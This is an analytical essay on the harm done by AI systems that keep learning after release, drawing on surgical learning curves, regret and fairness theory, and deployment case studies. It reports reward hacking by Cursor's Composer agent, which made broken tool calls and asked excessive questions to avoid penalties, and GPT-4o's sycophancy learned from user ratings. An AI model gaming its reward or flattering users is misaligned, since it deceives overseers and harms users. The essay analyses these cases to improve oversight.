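# Managing harm from AI systems that are still learning in use

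## Learning after deployment and the learning curve

Most AI systems stop learning before the public uses them. A developer trains the system, tests it, releases it and leaves it unchanged until the next version is ready. Some systems keep learning from their users after release. Such a system improves partly because its early users put up with mistakes that later users never see.

In surgery, too, the first patients to have a new operation face higher risks than later patients, and so do the first patients of each surgeon who takes it up. Medicine has developed supervision, staged introduction, monitoring and legal rules to limit this harm, and some of them may suit AI systems that learn in use.

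### Frozen systems, batch updates and live learning

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to a cutoff date, fix its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output), then test and release it. CodeBot is then a frozen system, which means that nothing a programmer types will change it. If the cutoff was January, CodeBot has no information about a software library released in March. It will also keep making the same error after a programmer has corrected it a hundred times.

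Developers can fix this with a batch update. They collect feedback, train a new version offline, test it, and release it in place of the old one. Users never deal with a system that is still learning, and the test results stay valid until the next release.

Live learning removes that separation. Whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, CodeBot's weights shift a little while it goes on serving everyone else. After six months its weights differ from the ones the testers examined, though nobody decided to release a new version. Batch learning is harder to distinguish from live learning when the batches are very short. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, for example, that the coding tool Cursor uses users' reactions to produce a new, tested version as often as every five hours.

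A practical reason to keep a system frozen is to preserve its certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating weights after release, describes lost certification as the main drawback of live learning, ahead of computing time. A released model accumulates a benchmark report, a safety review, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. Once the weights change, the sign-off no longer covers the model in use.

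### Where a lesson is kept, and how to undo it

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a system can keep what it has learned: the session, an external store, and the model's parameters, which for CodeBot are its weights. They write the state of a system after turn $t$ of session $s$ as $z_{s,t}$, and treat its answer to an input $x$ as a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. Learning at any level changes this state. A frozen system keeps its starting state, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$, so the same input has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day.

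Within a session, CodeBot can draw on its context window, the text available to the model while it produces an answer. If a programmer mentions at the start that the team indents with tabs, CodeBot will use tabs for the rest of the conversation, but it will not retain that preference after the session ends. Harm is possible even within a session, since Pacchiardi and colleagues point to current language models that lose accuracy, or stop refusing dangerous requests, over long sessions.

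A store is a file or database outside the model, where the system writes notes and reads them back in later sessions. The model's weights don't change, but notes alone can still improve its performance substantially. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested a model with frozen weights on 97 benchmark tasks, with four attempts at each. The model succeeded on 6.4% of single attempts without memory, about 10% with a memory built from experience, and 17% with one built from instruction. Undoing a bad lesson is usually easy, because someone can delete or edit the note. However, the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that these systems also summarise and merge their notes, which can overwrite the earlier records. A faulty lesson could then survive in a summary after someone has deleted the original.

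A lesson stored in a model's weights persists across sessions and reaches every user who shares the model. It is also much harder to remove, because it spreads over many weights, and Barez writes that nobody knows how to erase a harmful pattern from them reliably. The remaining option is rollback, returning the whole system to an earlier saved version. This works if the developer has kept a good copy and knows roughly when the trouble began, but it also discards anything useful the system has learned since that version. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that would pause or roll back learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system's behaviour will change. They offer this as a design direction and report no trial of it.

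The same three operations can show where a system has stored what it learned. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers learning in robots, points out that engineers can clear the context, remove records or restore the old weights, then check whether the improvement remains.

Researchers disagree about whether a stored note counts as learning. Barez argues in an essay that it doesn't, because the model only looks something up. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, count it because the system's behaviour changes with experience. The broader definition is more useful for tracking harm, because a bad suggestion does a programmer the same harm even if the bad lesson behind it was only stored in a database. The narrower definition matters more to whoever has to remove the lesson.

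### Exploration

A learning system that always picks the option that looks best so far can get stuck with a worse one. Suppose CodeBot knows two ways to repair a common bug. Programmers have accepted repair A 70% of the time over thousands of cases, and repair B once in three tries. If CodeBot always picks the repair with the better record, it will never offer B again. But if programmers would accept B 80% of the time, later users will miss out on ten good repairs for every hundred users, indefinitely.

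Exploration means trying an action partly to find out how well it works, at some risk to whoever is affected. Suppose CodeBot offers B another 50 times. If B's true rate is 80%, those 50 users accept about 40 repairs, compared with 35 under A, and later users gain too. If B's true rate is 40%, they accept about 20, which is 15 fewer than under A, and the only benefit is learning that A was the right choice. Nobody can know beforehand whether those 50 users will gain or lose. Researchers use "regret" to mean a learner's total shortfall compared with the best policy it could have followed from the start.

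In this example B has a fixed success rate, and the trials reveal it. A surgeon who tries a new operation also gets better at it, so the trials change the rate. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* (Corrigan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical operation B that does worse than the established operation A when a beginner performs it, and better when an expert does. A trial that averages over all surgeons could then favour A, favour B or find no difference, depending only on the share of patients treated by beginners. Early results for a live-learning AI system are ambiguous in the same way, because a poor start may mean that the approach is bad or that the system has not had enough practice with it.

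### The surgical learning curve

A learning curve shows how results improve with the number of cases done, until they level off. Corrigan and colleagues take the standard description from the trial methodologists Cook, Ramsay and Fayers, who described the curve by its starting level, its rate of learning (the slope) and the expert level at which performance settles (the plateau). All three matter to patients. Two surgeons can end up equally good even though one did far more damage along the way, by starting at a lower level or improving more slowly.

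Real curves are less regular. *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* (2024) describes a classic S-shaped curve, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a more common curve, in which it improves quickly, then more slowly, then levels off. Results sometimes dip after the plateau because skilled surgeons start to accept more difficult cases. A chart that doesn't account for difficulty would then show a decline, even though the surgeon is as skilled as before. Something similar could happen with CodeBot if programmers came to trust it and gave it harder work.

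A learning curve also depends on which measure of performance it plots. *Minimally Invasive Surgical Approaches to Colorectal Cancer* (2026) lists operating time, complications, blood loss, length of hospital stay and conversions among the measures in use. Operating time is easy to record, but patients care more about complications, and the two may level off after different numbers of cases. *The ethics of the learning curve in innovative surgery* (Muskens, Castlen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38 papers and found no agreed definition of "learning curve" for new procedures. A claim that an operation "takes 40 cases to learn" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure levelled off after 40 cases.

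People also use "learning curve" for two different processes. In one, a single surgeon learns an operation that others have already settled. In the other, a whole community is still working out the operation, and the innovators and early adopters change the technique as they learn from their first patients. Corrigan and colleagues separate the two because a randomised trial run during the second process may test a version of the operation that nobody still performs when the results come out.

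The risks differ as well. Muskens and colleagues compare a resident (a surgeon in training) who learns an established operation with a fully trained surgeon who attempts a new one. The resident has a supervisor who can take over and a team that has done the operation many times, and the operation's complications are well known. In a new operation, the whole team is inexperienced, and there may be no expert anywhere to call on.

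AI systems can follow either pattern. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that stored memories and weight updates can be separate for each user or pooled in one model. If each customer's CodeBot learns separately, every new customer starts a new learning curve, as every new surgeon does. If all customers share one model, they share one learning curve, and those who join later avoid the early period of poor performance.

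### Learning-period harm, residual error and drift

Suppose that 12 of every 100 suggestions from CodeBot contain a bug in its first month of live learning, and that this figure falls to 5 over six months and stays there. The 7 extra buggy suggestions per hundred in the first month are learning-period harm, meaning harm beyond what the same learner would cause once its results have stopped improving. The other 5 are residual error, which more practice will not remove, just as surgeons still have complications after their results level off.

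Now suppose the developers freeze CodeBot at 5. A year later the figure is 9, because libraries have changed and programmers ask for different things. The 4 extra bugs are drift, the decay of a frozen system as the world moves away from its training data. (Some writers, Barez among them, also use "drift" for changes that live learning itself causes, which is a separate matter.)

These are easy to mix up, and the mistake affects what people do next. Someone who attributes all 12 early bugs to learning overcounts by 5. Someone who compares the first month of a system that is still learning with the first month of a frozen system leaves out the drift that will affect the frozen system later. Close supervision of early cases can catch learning-period harm, but it's a poor remedy for drift, which shows up long after that supervision has ended.

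Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual*, give four causes of change after release. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Conditions change for outside reasons, such as seasons or worn hardware. The goals change. Situations also come up that no finite training period covered. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a policy that kept learning held its performance. Because they built the friction into the simulation, the test shows how drift works but not how fast it happens in other systems. They argue that with periodic retraining, performance follows a sawtooth, decaying between updates and jumping back up at each one.

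The surgical curve is a poor guide in one respect, because learning can make an AI system worse. Neural networks tend to overwrite old abilities when they learn new ones. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in planners for self-driving cars, a batch-update case in which developers retrain a released planner on new driving logs. Pooled over 12 runs of one planner, the driving score had dropped by the end of learning and stayed down. Backward transfer, a standard measure of how later learning affects earlier tasks, did not detectably change, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the drop.

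Barez describes how a system that learns in use could go wrong without any attack. Programmers often push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them have honest reasons. If updates to its weights favor user satisfaction, CodeBot gradually refuses less, even when it should refuse. Barez presents this as a scenario and reports no measurements. The harm would not appear as a rough start followed by improvement, and satisfaction scores might rise the whole time. It counts as learning-period harm if later learning repairs the loss. Otherwise, the system has settled on a worse plateau, and the damage becomes part of its residual error.

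### What medicine does, and which AI systems learn live

Medicine and its regulators use several arrangements to limit the harm that learners do:

- A proctor, an expert who watches a learner's real cases, judges whether the learner is competent and has whatever power to intervene the rules give.
- Staged introduction exposes more patients to a new operation only after it has passed a stage gate, a result that its users must show first; the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term follow-up) lays out such stages.
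- Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a regulator approves in advance which changes a device may undergo and how the maker will test each one.
- Outcome monitoring follows results case by case, often with a CUSUM, a running total of evidence that results have become worse than an agreed level, which raises an alarm at a set threshold.
- A registry keeps a standing record of all cases of a kind, across many sites, with their outcomes.
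- Liability law decides who pays when a learner injures someone.

Muskens and colleagues add that surgeons should disclose their inexperience with an operation to the patient. Their paper reviews ethical arguments, so it shows what surgeons and ethicists recommend. Outcome data would be needed to tell whether following the recommendations reduces harm.

The language models behind chatbots and coding agents mostly have frozen weights in 2026. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains that a chatbot which seems to remember its user is reading from a separate database. In October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still described agents' weights as fixed. Many of these products are still live learners by Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, because they learn within sessions and through the data they store. Updating the weights of general-purpose models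 during use remains largely a research subject.

Narrower systems learn more from live use. Transformer gives the example of social media algorithms that adapt to a user's interests in real time, and Behdin and colleagues add Cursor's code completion and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders. Developers are more cautious where mistakes can injure people. They retrain planning software for automated driving in batches, and regulated AI, including medical device software, is mostly either frozen or updated in batches.

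## How much harm the learning period causes

### Adding up the harm

CodeBot's extra bugs become rarer as it learns, so the figure for its first month doesn't give the total. To get the total, take the risk at each case, subtract the risk at the plateau, and add up the differences:

$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (r_t - r_\infty)$$

Here $r_t$ is the risk of harm at case $t$, $r_\infty$ is the risk at the plateau, and $n$ is the number of cases. Suppose CodeBot makes 10,000 suggestions a month and its bug rate falls in a straight line from 12% to a plateau of 5% over six months. The excess over the plateau averages 3.5 bugs per hundred suggestions, so the first 60,000 suggestions contain about 2,100 extra bugs.

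Regret compares the learner with the best policy instead of with its own plateau. If the best policy has risk $r^*$, regret counted in harms is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (r_t - r^*) = H + n(r_\infty - r^*)$$

The last term is the harm from settling on a policy worse than the best one. It grows with every case, whereas $H$ stops growing at the plateau. If CodeBot settles early and permanently on repair A when repair B is better, its learning period is short and does little harm, but its regret keeps rising.

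This equation assumes that the learner could have followed the best policy from the start. A recommender could have, because all its options were available on the first day, but a surgeon doing a first case can't choose to operate with an expert's skill. Some of the harm that beginners do while learning therefore doesn't count as regret, unless they could have sent the patient to someone better.

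### Bile duct injuries in gallbladder surgery

Surgeons began removing gallbladders by keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery in the late 1980s. They work with long instruments through small cuts, watch a flat video image, and can't feel the tissue with their hands. This makes it easier to mistake the main bile duct for the small duct from the gallbladder and cut the wrong one. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, most early adopters learned the operation on a course of one to three days, without structured supervision, and then returned to independent practice.

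Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 55 surgeons in the Southern Surgeons Club who had done 8,839 of these operations and caused 15 bile duct injuries. Of the factors in their regression, only the surgeon's experience with the operation significantly predicted an injury. The risk in their model fell from 1.7% for a surgeon's first case to 0.17% for the fiftieth.

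Estimating the total harm from those two numbers requires assuming a curve between them. If the risk falls by the same proportion with each case, from 1.7% at the first to 0.17% at the fiftieth, then the risk at case $t$ is $r_t = 0.017 \times 10^{-(t-1)/49}$, and a surgeon's first 50 cases lead to 0.335 expected injuries. At a constant risk of 0.17%, 50 cases would lead to 0.085. If 0.17% is the plateau, the excess is 0.25 injuries per surgeon, or one extra injured patient for every four surgeons who learn the operation.

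This estimate is rough because there were too few injuries to show much about the shape of the curve. If the risk falls very steeply over the first few cases and slowly after that (as a power of the number of cases), the same two endpoints give an excess of only about 0.09. The raw counts also suggest that 0.335 is too high. The 55 surgeons had 15 injuries in total, or 0.27 each, over an average of 160 operations per surgeon.

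Other data point to more harm. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, report a Belgian survey in which the injury rate was 1.3% for surgeons with fewer than 50 cases and 0.35% after that. This difference adds up to nearly half an extra injury per surgeon over the first 50 cases. Surgeons with more than 100 cases still caused some injuries, which this report classes as residual error. Gibbs and Auerbach link those injuries to the difficulty of judging anatomy through a camera.

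### Comparing with the operation patients could have had

A patient in 1990 was not choosing between a beginner and an expert at keyhole surgery. The usual alternative was open surgery by someone who had done it for years. If the risk of the best existing alternative is $b$, the total becomes

$$H_b = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (r_t - b) = H + n(r_\infty - b)$$

This can come out negative, which would mean that the new operation had prevented more harm than it caused.

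*Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* puts the injury rate in open surgery at about 0.125%. At that rate, 50 open operations would cause about 0.06 injuries, so the learner's excess injuries over the first 50 cases rise from 0.25 to 0.27. The excess also keeps growing after that, because an experienced keyhole surgeon, at 0.17%, still does worse than open surgery. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* gives the open rate only as below 0.2%. If it was just under that, an experienced keyhole surgeon does slightly better than open surgery and would need almost 800 more operations to make up for the first 50. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the injury rate of open surgery therefore determines whether keyhole surgery ever makes up for the harm done during learning.

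Bile duct injury is only one complication, and Gibbs and Auerbach note that clinical trials eventually found keyhole surgery less harmful overall than open surgery. A hospital that tracked only bile duct injuries might have rejected an operation that left its patients better off.

Keyhole surgery was the established method by the time surgeons started to remove gallbladders with robots. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, used US Medicare claims from 2010 to 2019 to follow 4,443 surgeons who took up the robotic method. They estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic cases to bring bile duct injuries down to the keyhole rate, but 87% of the surgeons did fewer than 10. Overall complication rates were about the same for the two methods, so the extra harm was in bile duct injuries, which are rare but serious.

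Most of those surgeons never got to the point where their results levelled off, and their patients were exposed to the early learning period, when risk was highest, with little later benefit. A company that runs a live-learning system for a few weeks and then drops it would likewise expose people to the early risk for little later benefit.

### Early deaths and later gains

In transposition of the great arteries, a baby's two main arteries leave the heart from the wrong chambers, so most of the blood reaching the body has not picked up oxygen in the lungs. From the late 1950s, surgeons treated this by redirecting blood inside the heart, using the Senning operation or the later Mustard operation. Both left the weaker right side of the heart pumping blood to the whole body, and doctors worried about how long that side would last. The arterial switch, first performed successfully in 1975, instead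 moves the arteries to the correct chambers.

Bull and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2000) described one centre's change to the arterial switch operation. More infants died early while the surgeons were learning it, and later patients did better. Results are now very good. *The Arterial Switch in the Modern Era* (Barron, 2023) discusses a UK registry of nearly 1,800 patients, 97.6% of whom survived to leave hospital.

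A rule against any rise in early deaths would have kept surgeons on the older operations. Whether that would have been worse depends on how many later patients benefit and by how much. Suppose the change-over causes 10 extra deaths at one hospital, and the new operation then saves two more infants in every hundred than the old one did. The hospital would have to treat 500 infants with the new operation before the lives saved equaled the lives lost, which would take 25 years at 20 infants a year.

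The gain from the switch is also harder to measure than its hospital results suggest. *Long-Term Results After Senning and Mustard Operations for d-Transposition* (Kari, Ortac and colleagues, 2026) followed 417 patients who had the older operations in Munich. Forty years later, 81.6% of the Senning patients and 66.7% of the Mustard patients were alive. The Senning figure was only slightly below that of the general population. Some of the gap between the two operations arose because surgeons tended to use the Mustard for more complex cases. Barron writes that nobody yet knows how patients with the switch will do in their fifties and beyond. The surgeons who changed over in the 1980s accepted extra deaths immediately for a benefit that would take decades to confirm, and they had less reason to change if they were already good at the Senning.

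The switch shows that the least harmful option in the first year can be the wrong one over thirty years. I would not treat it as proof that the later benefits of learning make up for the harm it causes.

### Learning separately and learning together

Hospitals that adopted the switch later could draw on others' experience, but their own surgeons still had to learn it. *Interventions after Arterial Switch* reports that 6 of 24 patients in Vilnius survived in the first decade, 47 of 56 in the second and 42 of 44 in the third. The centre did about four of these operations a year. Lithuania regained independence during the first decade, and the economic trouble that followed affected its hospitals, so inexperience explains only part of the early deaths.

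Suppose a thousand surgeons learn keyhole gallbladder surgery and cause an average of 0.25 extra injuries each while learning, or 250 in total. Now suppose a thousand copies of a surgical AI immediately share everything they learn, and learn as much from each case as a surgeon does. Together, the copies go through the first 50 cases only once, so they cause 0.25 extra injuries in total. Even if the AI needed a hundred times as many cases to learn, it would cause about 25.

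Pooling is never quite immediate. If all thousand copies operate once before they share anything, a thousand patients face the first-case risk of 1.7%, and the expected number of injuries is 17, compared with 1.7 at the plateau. The developer could avoid most of these injuries by starting with a few copies.

Theoretical results also show that shared experience helps a lot. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner that can watch others try the options can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. When the best option varies from person to person, the learner has to know who received each option as well as how it turned out. Copies of a medical AI in different hospitals would therefore need to share details about patients along with the results.

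A shared system can also spread one mistake to every copy. Suppose a bad update raises the injury rate of all thousand copies from 0.17% back to 1.7%, an increase of 1.53 percentage points per operation. After about 16 operations per copy, the update has caused 250 extra injuries, as many as pooling prevented. A surgeon who picks up a bad habit, by contrast, mostly harms their own patients. Shared learning causes far fewer injuries on average, but only if somebody notices a bad update quickly.

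These calculations are for a hypothetical system. They also assume that one model can serve every hospital equally well, but what it learns from one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's.

### Why low average regret is weak comfort

Theorists usually judge a learner by how fast its total regret grows with the number of cases, $T$. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ is the best any learner can guarantee in the worst case (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018, *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*). The average regret per case then shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

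In the worst case, total regret keeps growing even as the average per case falls. Leaving out constants, a million cases give an average regret of 0.001 and a total of 1,000, while a hundred million give an average of 0.0001 and a total of 10,000. This hardly matters if a unit of regret is a click that a website missed, but if it is a death, the system with the lower average may have caused ten times as many. A learner can do much better on easier problems. Under conditions that Raghavan and colleagues describe, total regret grows no faster than about the cube root of the number of cases ($T^{1/3}$), or around 100 units in a million cases.

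Adding up losses also treats every mistake as one that later successes can offset. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that some mistakes are irreparable. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and they multiply the payoffs instead of adding them.

A system with a 99.9% chance of getting safely through each case has an average shortfall of 0.001, the same as in the million-case example. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 1,000 cases is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues want the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average, to approach zero. They show that this is possible in some settings if the learner can ask an expert for help.

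### Who bears the cost

A single regret figure also doesn't show who was harmed. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Updating the system in batches doesn't remove this conflict. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in deployed learning, explains that a system which minimises regret for its present users collects poor data for choosing the best policy afterwards. Pure exploration would produce the best data for the next version, but it would leave present users worse off.

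*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a clinical trial in which each round is a different patient. Average regret can be low even if the trial tested drugs carelessly on its first patients, because the later patients outnumber them. Simple regret, another common measure, covers only the last round and so leaves out the early patients.

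Their alternative, Nash regret, replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean (multiply the $T$ values together and take the $T$-th root), which low values pull down more. Suppose 10 patients get a drug that works 10% of the time, and the next 90 get one that works 90% of the time. The ordinary average of their chances of success is 0.82, which is 0.08 below the better drug's 0.9. The geometric mean is about 0.72, or 0.18 below, so Nash regret gives more weight to the early patients' low chances.

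Harm during the learning period still adds little to Nash regret. Barman and colleagues' method starts by choosing options at random for $16\sqrt{kT \log T / \log k}$ rounds, where $k$ is the number of options and $T$ is the total number of rounds. With two drugs and a million patients, a coin toss decides the drug for about 100,000 patients. The method nonetheless has nearly the lowest Nash regret that any method can guarantee. One reason is that Nash regret uses each patient's expected result before the toss, so a coin toss between a good drug and a useless one counts as giving each patient half the benefit of the good drug.

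Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that patients live through one sequence of treatments, not an average over all possible sequences. Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean of the values of the options the learner actually chose. If one option has no value, giving it to a single patient brings that mean to zero, so no learner that tries every option can guarantee a good result. Ghosh avoids this problem by assuming that every option has at least some value, which is a strong assumption for an untested treatment.

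*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) uses a scale that runs from the average user to the worst-off user alone. As the standard moves toward the worst-off user, the number of users a learner needs before its guarantee is useful grows exponentially. When only the worst-off user counts, there is no useful guarantee. This makes sense, because a learner that doesn't yet know which option is worse may have to give it to somebody.

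The learning period can also harm some groups more than others. Raghavan and colleagues construct a case in which a standard learning algorithm does worse for a minority when it also learns from the majority. The minority's regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, but would have stayed constant if the minority had used the system alone. In a slight variation, the majority's data helps the minority instead, and no algorithm can get the better result in both cases.

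Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, reply that the example is "somewhat pathological" because it depends on a fixed number of rounds, and the harm disappears as that number grows without limit. I think this objection narrows the result but doesn't refute it, since real deployments end.

More troubling, Baek and Farias show that minimizing total regret can place all the harm of testing on the group with worse prospects. Suppose groups A and B can both take a treatment that works half the time, but nobody yet knows how good it is. Group A also has a treatment that works 60% of the time, and group B has one that works 90% of the time. Each test of the shared treatment lowers a patient's chance of success by 10 percentage points in A and 40 in B, compared with the group's other treatment. The policy with the lowest total regret therefore runs all its tests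 on A, and B benefits from the results without being tested.

Sharing the burden of learning more evenly may add little to the total. In a case study on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients, Baek and Farias found that a fairer policy evened out the benefits of learning across race and age groups with a small increase in total regret. They used an existing dataset, so their result is an estimate under their model rather than an observed outcome in patients treated under the policy.

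Sometimes a learning system can avoid deliberate exploration. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if users vary enough, a system that always picks the option that looks best does almost as well as any other, and the harm to minorities nearly vanishes. The differences between users supply the information that exploration would otherwise provide. The proof assumes random variation in every feature the system uses, so a developer would have to check whether real users vary that way.

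### Measured learning curves for AI systems

Few AI developers have published learning curves from after release, and the published curves mostly track sales, clicks or test scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. Systems that did run in production usually improved on the existing method by one or two percent.

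*SalesLoop* (2026) comes closest to measuring how a system performs over time as it learns in use. The system ranks sales leads and learns from sales results in repeated rounds. Its developers compared it with the existing alternative, a fixed ranking, in two provinces for 160 days. It did better than the fixed ranking almost at once in one province, but in the other it first did worse for a short period. The harm during that period was the sales lost relative to the fixed ranking.

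After that, the system's cumulative lead over the fixed ranking grew by about 1.0 sale a day in one province and 1.4 in the other. This steady growth means that its daily advantage was constant, although the developers take it as a sign that the system was still improving. If it had been, the lead would have grown by more each day.

The other curves come from batch updates. *SR-Agent* (2026) adjusts product recommendations in an online shop, and the share of targeted faults it fixed rose from 49.2% at the first update to 83.1% at the tenth. Clicks were up 0.55% after a month of live use. *Sports Agent* (2026), which answers questions about sports data, went through 30 versions and improved from 78.2 to 89.0 on a fixed test. It peaked at version 19, and some updates made it worse because fixing one kind of error caused others. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a retrained model was less accurate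 than the previous version, which had scored 99.3%, and the system rolled back.

These scores don't measure how many people a system harmed while it was learning. Figures for self-driving cars, which developers also update in batches, come closer to measuring this harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counted 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles of autonomous driving in California between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell over that period, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The figures also combine several companies, so a real decline could come from a change in which companies were driving as well as from better software.

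## Whether a deployed system should learn from live use

Developers have little data on how much harm learning systems do, so the choice between freezing a system and letting it learn still depends heavily on argument. The fullest case for live learning comes from Behdin and colleagues, who presented it in 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. It has four premises:

- The world is too complex, and changes too much, for a finite training period to cover.
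- A released system receives feedback that its developers can trust.
- Learning from that feedback as it arrives works better than retraining from time to time.
- Developers can contain the risks.

If any of these is false for a given system, the case for letting that system learn live fails.

### A world too large to train for

A frozen system has trouble with rust, changing tastes and new software libraries, but the first premise is broader than the need to keep up with such changes. Behdin and colleagues rely on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that real surroundings are always more complex than any system in them can represent. A system of limited capacity may therefore do better by constantly adapting to its current situation than by settling on one policy for every situation. Even if no programming language ever changed, a version of CodeBot too small to be good at all of them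 would benefit from learning to favour Python while a team works in Python, then shifting when the team moves to Java.

Some tasks are small enough that a system can finish learning them. Behdin and colleagues' example is a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so more practice can't improve its results. A more common argument against learning in use is that broad training prepares a system well enough for whatever it meets. Behdin and colleagues reply that such training gives a system a good start but ties it to conditions like those it trained on. Even a factory robot that repeats one movement all day loses accuracy as its joints wear.

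That reply shows that most frozen systems will need changing at some point, but not how soon. A joint that wears out over a year leaves plenty of time to train and test a replacement policy.

### Whether developers can trust the feedback

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that keep receiving a trustworthy reward signal after release, and they concede that many systems don't. A factory can rate everything a robot vacuum cleaner does, but in a home the feedback is sporadic, and a failing sensor can mislead the learner. They count clicks, revenue and the share of suggestions that users accept as reliable feedback, though experience with coding assistants suggests that this is too generous.

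The coding tool Cursor, which became Grok Build on November 30, 2026 according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, has trained two models on its users' reactions. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

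$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when it has a weaker guess.

The training method needs reactions to the current version's suggestions, because reactions to an older version's no longer give a valid estimate of how to improve. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions, trains on them and releases the next version every one and a half to two hours. Strictly speaking, this is batch training with a very short cycle. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, leaving them about 21 fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

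GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub now also measures how much of each accepted suggestion programmers keep.

Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands, and it is updated on a five-hour cycle. It has learned two ways to reward hack, that is, to score well on the measured reward without doing the better work the reward was meant to capture.

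One hack involved tool calls, the structured requests through which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call scored nothing, while an honest attempt that failed was penalized. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an honest attempt at a hard task on which Composer succeeds 30% of the time averages $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and a broken call scores 0. Training strengthens whatever scores higher, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the honest attempt. They don't explain in their post how they discovered the problem.

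The other hack was harder to fix because it exaggerated a useful behaviour. Composer lost reward for bad edits but not for asking questions, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, so they couldn't simply penalise questions. But nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and the share of responses with edits kept falling. The developers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

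In both hacks, the model exploited a neutral score for not doing the work. Tab also gets a neutral score when it shows nothing, but its developers want it to show nothing when it has only a weak guess, whereas a user who asks Composer for an edit usually wants the edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will not accept a model that merely scores well. This works only if users notice the problem and dislike it, and it works best when they react quickly. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour, but its developers expect future agents to work alone for hours, which would make feedback less frequent, though probably more informative.

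Learning from users can go wrong when they like a system's faults, as OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows. OpenAI had trained a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in a batch update that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version's sycophancy, which included flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward that kept this behaviour in check.

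Offline tests of the new version of GPT‑4o looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

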